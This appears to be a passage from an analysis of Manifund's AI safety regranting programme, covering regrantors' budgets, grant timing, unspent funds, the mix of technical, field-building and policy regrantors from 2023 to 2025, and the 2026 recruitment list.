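| Regrantor | Grants | Amount granted | Latest known budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | 22 | $448,000 | $350,000 |
| Joel Becker | 11 | $350,000 | $350,000 |
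| Ryan Kidd | 38 | $213,000 | $175,000 |
| Gavin Leech | 9 | $168,000 | At least about $167,000 |
| Richard Ngo | 3 | $120,000 | $125,000 |
| Ethan Perez | 2 | $110,000 | $125,000 |
| Lauren Mangla | 4 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Thomas Larsen | 5 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Alexandra Bates | 2 | $100,000 | $125,000 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | 7 | $94,000 | $125,000 |
| Austin Chen | 30 | $92,000 | None listed |
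| Marius Hobbhahn | 10 | $83,000 | $100,000 |
| Nuño Sempere and Isaak Freeman | 3 | $200 | None listed |
| Lisa Thiergart | 0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Tamay Besiroglu | 0 | $0 | $100,000 |

The index is nearly complete for the four people whose accounts can be used to check it. It includes all of Kidd's and Becker's grants but omits $1,500 that Nanda gave to an interpretability workshop and $5,000 that Abramovitch gave to a study of AI safety media. Outside gifts made little difference to these four during the cycle. Nanda received $29,000 in donations, but only after the cycle had ended.

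Nanda, Becker and Kidd made 51% of the grants by value, mostly because Manifund allocated them 42% of the budget. Money left over from 2024 explains much of the rest of this concentration. The five largest spenders gave 66% of the total. In 2023 the five large regrantors had 78% of the money in the two pools, so spending became less concentrated, though by less than the similar starting budgets might suggest.

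Ten grants of $50,000 or more made up 43% of the money, while almost half of the 146 grants were for $5,000 or less. Kidd made more than three times as many grants as Becker but gave away much less. Organisers need both the number of grants and the amounts to judge whether regrantors are active, because Ngo used nearly his whole budget on only three grants.

The timing was much better than in 2023.

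| Quarter | Money granted | Share of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | $478,000 | 24% |
| July to September 2025 | $258,000 | 13% |
| October to December 2025 | $399,000 | 20% |
| January to March 2026 | $582,000 | 29% |
| April to June 2026 | $261,000 | 13% |

Regrantors granted only about $42,000 in June 2026, the last month of the cycle. The previous quarter was the busiest, when five of them gave Forethought $365,000. Regrantors didn't rush to spend their budgets at the end, probably because they could keep their balances, as Nanda and Kidd both did after June.

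With no deadline, regrantors had left an estimated $390,000 unspent by the end of June, based on comparing the known budgets, increases and 2024 balances with the grants. Thiergart and Besiroglu account for $200,000 of this, Nanda for about $61,000 and Kidd for about $45,000. Most of the rest belonged to Abramovitch, Bates, Hobbhahn and Perez. The total would be lower if Manifund had moved the two inactive regrantors' budgets to other people without announcing it. Otherwise, regrantors left much more unspent than the $100,000 gap between budgets and grants on the dashboard.

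### Warning signs and remedies

When regrantors were slow to write up grants in July 2023, Manifund ran a "grantathon" with three writing sessions and individual feedback, then held office hours for regrantors and recipients. The open call for proposals also brought in projects Manifund wouldn't otherwise have seen, and Chen spent half his own budget on them. But Manifund noticed that regrantors generally preferred projects they had initiated themselves, so more applications won't necessarily lead them to spend unused budgets.

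Standoffs are harder to spot because everyone involved may like the project. Chen recalled in Richardson's review that regrantors thought Timaeus and Apollo were obviously good but weren't sure who should pay for them. For Timaeus, Rachel Weinberg offered to add 10% to other regrantors' contributions, and Hubinger accepted. Becker sometimes made a small early grant to signal his interest. Regrantors can still split a grant between several budgets, as four did in March 2026 when they each gave $10,000 to Transluce, a group working on public oversight of AI. Splitting a grant requires regrantors to talk to each other, and discussion in the 2023 regrantors' chat faded after a couple of months.

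A regrantor who starts funding projects outside their speciality may be running out of good ideas within it. Hobbhahn had wanted to use his budget for individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. But in December 2025 he gave Lightcone $25,000, which he described on Manifund as about half of his remaining money. He gave sound reasons for the grant, including his MATS students' enthusiasm for Lightcone's venue. Still, a regrantor in this position might benefit more from help finding projects than from more money.

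Chen noticed that the less suitable regrants in Richardson's review were all for $100,000 or more, went to established organisations that already had plenty of money, and came from a single regrantor who was extremely busy. He didn't want to ban such grants, because putting a whole budget into one project is sometimes right. Smaller starting budgets make them less likely and give the organiser a chance to talk to the regrantor before adding more money.

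Inactive regrantors are the easiest to detect, but Manifund doesn't seem to have had a good remedy for them. In 2024 it took back Gleave's unspent money only after the cycle had ended, and it still listed full budgets for Thiergart and Besiroglu nine months after announcing them. It would do better to contact anyone who has made no grants after three or four months and, unless they have a specific project in mind, offer most of their budget to someone else. The original regrantor could ask for the money back when they found something to fund.

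## How the mix of technical, field-building and policy people changed

Technical people made up about two fifths of the regrantors in both 2023 and 2025. Their share of the budgets fell from 80% to 50%, mainly because Manifund stopped giving a few of them eight times as much as everyone else. Manifund has not published such a breakdown, and some of these results depend on how one classifies a few people.

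### Sorting the regrantors

The table sorts people by their main job when they received the budget. It ignores what they did before or afterwards, and what they hoped to fund. There are four groups:

- technical research, including running an organisation that mainly does it
- field-building, which means training, recruiting, hosting or connecting people who work on AI safety
- policy and strategy, which means studying or influencing how governments and society handle AI
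- other

| Group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Hubinger, Hume, Gleave, Hendrycks, Aschenbrenner, Suzman | Hubinger, Gleave, Hendrycks, Nanda | Nanda, Perez, Hobbhahn, Becker, Thiergart |
| Field-building | Kidd, Araujo | Kidd | Kidd, Bates, Mangla |
| Policy and strategy | None | None | Larsen, Ngo |
| Other | Abramovitch, Kleinwaks, Chen, Weinberg, Freeman, Mowshowitz, Becker, Sempere | Aschenbrenner | Leech, Abramovitch, Besiroglu |

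The 2023 column leaves out Qualy, who withdrew within weeks. The 2024 column includes the six people who seem to have received new money that year. The 2025 column includes the thirteen people on Manifund's January 2026 list, so it leaves out O'Gara, as well as Chen, who made grants but had no listed budget.

Two people changed groups. Becker was an organiser and forecaster in 2023 and worked at METR by 2025. Aschenbrenner left OpenAI in 2024, around the time Manifund was handing out new budgets, and became an investor.

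### Heads and dollars

| Group | 2023 people | 2023 budget | 2024 people | 2024 budget | 2025 people | 2025 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 6 (38%) | 80% | 4 (67%) | 68% | 5 (38%) | 50% |
| Field-building | 2 (13%) | 4% | 1 (17%) | 18% | 3 (23%) | 20% |
| Policy and strategy | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 2 (15%) | 11% |
| Other | 8 (50%) | 16% | 1 (17%) | 14% | 3 (23%) | 19% |
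| Total | 16 | $2.55 million | 6 | About $1.43 million | 13 | About $2.04 million |

The 2023 figures are based on the starting maximums, and the 2025 figures are based on the latest known budgets, including top-ups. The 2024 figures are the least reliable because they are based on the smallest possible budgets for Hendrycks and Aschenbrenner and the assumption that Hubinger had $250,000, like Kidd and Nanda.

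In 2023, technical people had a larger share of the money than of the regrantor positions, mostly because Manifund gave out budgets of two sizes. All five people with $400,000 were company researchers or directors of technical organisations. Of the eleven with $50,000, only Ted Suzman of ARC Evals counts as technical, and that classification is a guess because his profile lists his employer but not his job. If Manifund had divided the same money equally among all sixteen, technical people would have held 38% of it.

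In 2025 the starting budgets, apart from Nanda's, were nearly equal, and technical people held about 45% of the money. Top-ups, mostly Becker's, then raised their share to 50%.

The small group of 2023 was much more varied. It included a mathematics student, a crypto trader and Gavriel Kleinwaks, whom Manifund called its only regrantor focused on biosecurity. Seven of the sixteen regrantors that year had jobs that weren't mainly about AI, while in 2025 only Abramovitch clearly had such a job.

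Manifund's description of the programme also narrowed. An early version of the programme page described most regrantors as focused on global catastrophic risk in general. By March 2025, Manifund had added "specifically on AI safety". One commenter on Manifund's launch post had already found the 2023 group "very AI safety focused". The commenter wanted more attention to reforming the effective altruism movement's institutions. Chen thought this was important but perhaps not something regranting could fix.

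### Moving the hard cases

The classification of Hendrycks and Gleave affects the result most, since they had $800,000 between them in 2023. Both led organisations that do research and field-building. They count as technical here because research was central to both organisations, but someone else could reasonably call them field-builders.

Several of the 2025 regrantors are just as hard to place:

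- Lisa Thiergart had been research lead of a technical governance team before she moved to AI security. Security is technical work, but an organisation that prepares defences against state-backed hackers is also close to policy.
- Richard Ngo describes himself on Manifund as an "AI safety and governance researcher", which covers two groups.
- Thomas Larsen worked on *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story. His team's own funding page on Manifund calls its work "AI forecasting and policy research", so he is under policy and strategy.
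- Joel Becker measured AI capabilities at METR. His job title was technical, but he had come to it from organising and forecasting.
- Gavin Leech ran a general research consultancy. According to his Manifund profile, he was most interested in funding technical work, but the sorting rule only considers his job.

The next table shows each group's share of the budgets in 2023, 2024 and 2025 after moving some of these people.

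| Change | Technical research | Field-building | Policy and strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80%, 68%, 50% | 4%, 18%, 20% | 0%, 0%, 11% |
| Hendrycks and Gleave to field-building | 49%, 35%, 50% | 35%, 51%, 20% | 0%, 0%, 11% |
| Ngo and Leech to technical research | 80%, 68%, 64% | 4%, 18%, 20% | 0%, 0%, 5% |
| Thiergart to policy, Becker to other in 2025 | 80%, 68%, 28% | 4%, 18%, 20% | 0%, 0%, 16% |
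| Aschenbrenner to technical research in 2024 | 80%, 82%, 50% | 4%, 18%, 20% | 0%, 0%, 11% |

There is no clear rise in field-builders. If Hendrycks and Gleave are counted as field-builders, the group's share of the money rose from 35% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, then fell to 20% in 2025. More regrantors had ordinary field-building jobs in 2025, but three out of thirteen, compared with two out of sixteen earlier, is not much of a trend.

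The evidence that the technical share fell is slightly stronger. The technical share of budgets doesn't fall if Hendrycks and Gleave are classed as non-technical, but both granted much less than their $400,000 maximums in 2023. Gleave granted about $36,000 and Hendrycks probably $190,000, so the three company researchers must have granted roughly $1.17 million of the large regrantors' $1.4 million. Those three researchers' grants made up more than 60% of all regrants by value that year. Technical people made about 50% of regrants by value in 2025, so their share of the money granted fell even if Hendrycks and Gleave are not counted as technical. It would not have fallen if Ngo and Leech were also counted as technical.

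It's also unclear whether 2025 was the first year with policy regrantors. That year's policy group would be empty if Ngo were counted as a technical researcher and Larsen as a forecaster. Three of the 2023 regrantors could also be counted as policy people: Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy among other things; Kleinwaks, whose Manifund profile mentions policy as well as biosecurity; and Renan Araujo, who later joined a policy institute. Together they had only 6% of that year's budgets. Policy and strategy people held at most about a sixth of the money in any year, and none of the thirteen 2025 regrantors had a job in lobbying or campaigning.

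### Employers

In its 2023 application to Open Philanthropy, Manifund listed Anthropic and OpenAI first among its regrantors' employers, followed by six nonprofits. That order reflects the size of the regrantors' budgets better than the number of regrantors at each employer.

| Employer | 2023 people | 2023 budget | 2024 people | 2024 budget | 2025 people | 2025 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
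| AI companies | 3 | 47% | 2 | 35% | 3 | 28% |
| Nonprofits | 8 | 43% | 3 | 51% | 7 | 51% |
| Independent, student or other business | 5 | 10% | 1 | 14% | 3 | 20% |

The clearest change of the three years was the fall in company employees' share of the budgets, by about two fifths between 2023 and 2025, though they were a small minority throughout. The 2025 share includes Besiroglu's start-up, Mechanize, and is 23% without it. Classifying Hendrycks and Gleave differently does not change the result, because both worked for nonprofits.

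The drop was steeper in money granted, from over 60% in 2023 to 28% in 2025. The 2024 figure is less reliable. If Aschenbrenner received his budget while he was still at OpenAI, company employees held 49% that year, and the whole drop came in 2025.

The change may not last. Manifund's 2026 plans for partly and fully self-funded regrantors favour people with company shares to sell, although Manifund said it was especially keen on people whose networks it doesn't yet cover well.

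### What the regrantors funded

In 2023 the funded projects were mostly in the same fields as the regrantors with large budgets. Manifund labelled 27 of the projects funded on its site as technical AI safety, and they received $1.57 million. Ten projects labelled AI governance received $112,000, and four labelled biosecurity received $97,000. Projects could have more than one label, and the totals include money from ordinary donors and from Manifund's prize-and-investment scheme, so they are only a rough guide to regrants.

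Technical projects outnumbered governance projects by nearly three to one and received fourteen times as much money. The average was about $58,000 for a technical project and $11,000 for a governance project. Kleinwaks provided over 40% of the biosecurity money with one $41,700 grant, which helped a team prepare a proposal to the UK government.

By 2025 the money was spread much more widely. Manifund's dashboard doesn't give totals by subject, but it ranks the twenty largest projects, which received about $1.5 million, or 78% of that cycle's regrants. The following totals count each of these projects under one subject.

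| Subject | Projects | Regrants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 7 | $380,000 | 25% |
| Strategy | 1 (Forethought) | $365,000 | 24% |
| Field-building and career support | 5 | $345,000 | 22% |
| Media and public explanation | 5 | $315,000 | 21% |
| Hard to classify | 2 | $130,000 | 8% |

In 2023, projects with a technical label received about 76% of the money. Labels overlapped that year, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but the labelling alone can't explain the difference. Even if all the field-building projects, the two unclear ones and every project outside the top twenty were counted as technical, the technical share of all 2025 regrants would be only 66%.

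The regrantors' jobs explain little of this. Nanda leads a technical team, but about 69% of the money he granted went to a fellowship for people who blog about AI, a philanthropic advising project, and Forethought, a strategy group. He and Perez, another technical researcher, gave $300,000 of Forethought's $365,000. Perez wrote that Forethought's work had led him and some of his collaborators to research areas they hadn't considered, so he valued the group partly for its use to technical research.

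Larsen, the strategy researcher, gave $40,000 to a technical research project and another $40,000 to research on acausal interactions, in which agents coordinate by predicting each other instead of communicating. Leech wrote that technical work interested him most, but later put more than half his money into a feature film.

Gleave had also funded work outside his own field, giving $100,000 of his 2024 budget to SaferAI. He told Richardson that it was one of very few policy-focused organisations in the European Union to have "gained any traction there". Kidd's 2024 spending was closer to his job. According to Manifund, about half went to an AI safety textbook, training programmes and a hub in Sydney.

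Hardly any of the 2025 money went to conventional policy work. Kidd's five grants to governance projects, a campaign for a US-China treaty on AI, and public advocacy about AI risk totalled $34,000, less than 2% of the cycle's regrants. Kidd, Nanda and Chen together gave another $15,000 to Larsen's team. Nearly all of the shift towards strategy came from funding for Forethought, which studies how to handle superintelligence rather than promoting particular laws.

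### The 2026 wish list

In its list of desired regrantors for 2026, Manifund wrote that many of its past regrants had been "more focused on technical AI safety" and that it would love to include more people thinking about policy and advocacy. The technical focus was certainly there in 2023. It was less pronounced in 2025, though there were still too few policy and advocacy grants.

| Category | People | Examples |
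|---|---|---|
| Previous regrantors | 8 | Joel Becker, Ryan Kidd |
| Others with good track records | 4 | Linchuan Zhang, Misha Yagudin |
| Employees of AI companies | 6 | Neel Nanda, Avital Balwit |
| Investors | 2 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ivan Bercovich |
| Founders and successful grantees | 4 | Jesse Hoogland, Jordan Schneider |
| Policy and advocacy | 5 | Nathan Calvin, Michael Trazzi |
| People with interesting networks | 1 | Noah Birnbaum |
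| "Take-havers", meaning people with original views on AI | 4 | Oliver Habryka, Richard Ngo |

The five people in the policy and advocacy category make up 15% of the list, the same share as policy and strategy people had in 2025. Adding Larsen and Ngo, whom Manifund put in other categories, brings the share to 21%. With equal budgets of $50,000, the policy group's share of the money would equal its share of the list, about double its share of the money in 2025. Technical people and AI company employees would still outnumber the policy group.

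The kind of policy person would change more than the number. The earlier strategy regrantors mostly wrote and did research. Calvin is general counsel at Encode and has helped pass state laws on AI safety. Trazzi organises protests and made a documentary about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. In 2024, Kidd gave $6,000 towards finishing a documentary on the same bill.

Manifund also wanted people who would connect it to other countries, fields and age groups. It named only one, a college student on leave to work at Constellation, and admitted that the list could use more such people. It was still looking for people in forecasting and in AI welfare, which concerns whether AI systems' interests matter morally.

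### How technical should the cohort be?

Donors can't easily judge an unfinished research agenda or an unknown researcher, but a specialist who has worked with that researcher often can. Manifund wrote in 2026 that many of its best regrantors had worked at AI companies, and it values their inside knowledge. Nanda regularly meets people at the start of their careers through his mentoring. The 2025 grants are also some evidence against the worry that technical people will only fund technical work.

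The same appeal contains good evidence for a broader cohort. Manifund described six early successes, and regrantors from the "other" group, which had only 16% of the 2023 budgets, helped fund five of them. Becker paid for Rob Long's research on AI consciousness and was one of two funders of ChinaTalk. Chen and Abramovitch funded Neuronpedia, a tool for studying the inside of AI models, and Joseph Bloom, who later worked with it. Abramovitch and Weinberg also contributed to Timaeus, where Hubinger was the main funder, and Abramovitch contributed to Apollo.

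Six examples chosen with hindsight can't settle the question, especially since Manifund used an AI system to help rank its past grants. Abramovitch also had technical help from Nanda, who had strongly recommended Bloom. Still, the examples suggest that someone outside technical research can make good technical grants by asking the right person. Whether technical regrantors can make good policy grants is harder to test, because they have made so few.

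A policy specialist might notice staff, campaigns and legislative openings that a researcher would miss. Employees of AI companies may also be reluctant to publicly fund criticism of their employers, though there is no direct evidence that this has affected their grants. Richardson, who works at Manifund, called the political side of AI safety "generally undervalued and underfunded" on a Manifund fundraising page for AIPN, a group that seeks AI legislation in the United States. He had given AIPN $100,000 himself, which shows that he took this view seriously and also that he was not neutral.

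US charity law limits how much a policy regrantor could do about this, because it bars Manifund from funding election campaigns and restricts its lobbying. AIPN was raising money for a 501(c)(4), a US nonprofit that can lobby much more freely but whose donors get no charitable tax deduction. Manifund can still fund some advocacy. In 2023 Chen used part of his budget to support Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, and Manifund replaced its standard agreement with one that allowed this work.

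A policy regrantor could still fairly easily fund research, journalism, public education and training for future policy staff. That is a good reason to include a few policy people, especially since Manifund has had almost none. But donors who mainly want to change legislation would do better to give directly to an organisation that can lobby, even without the tax deduction.
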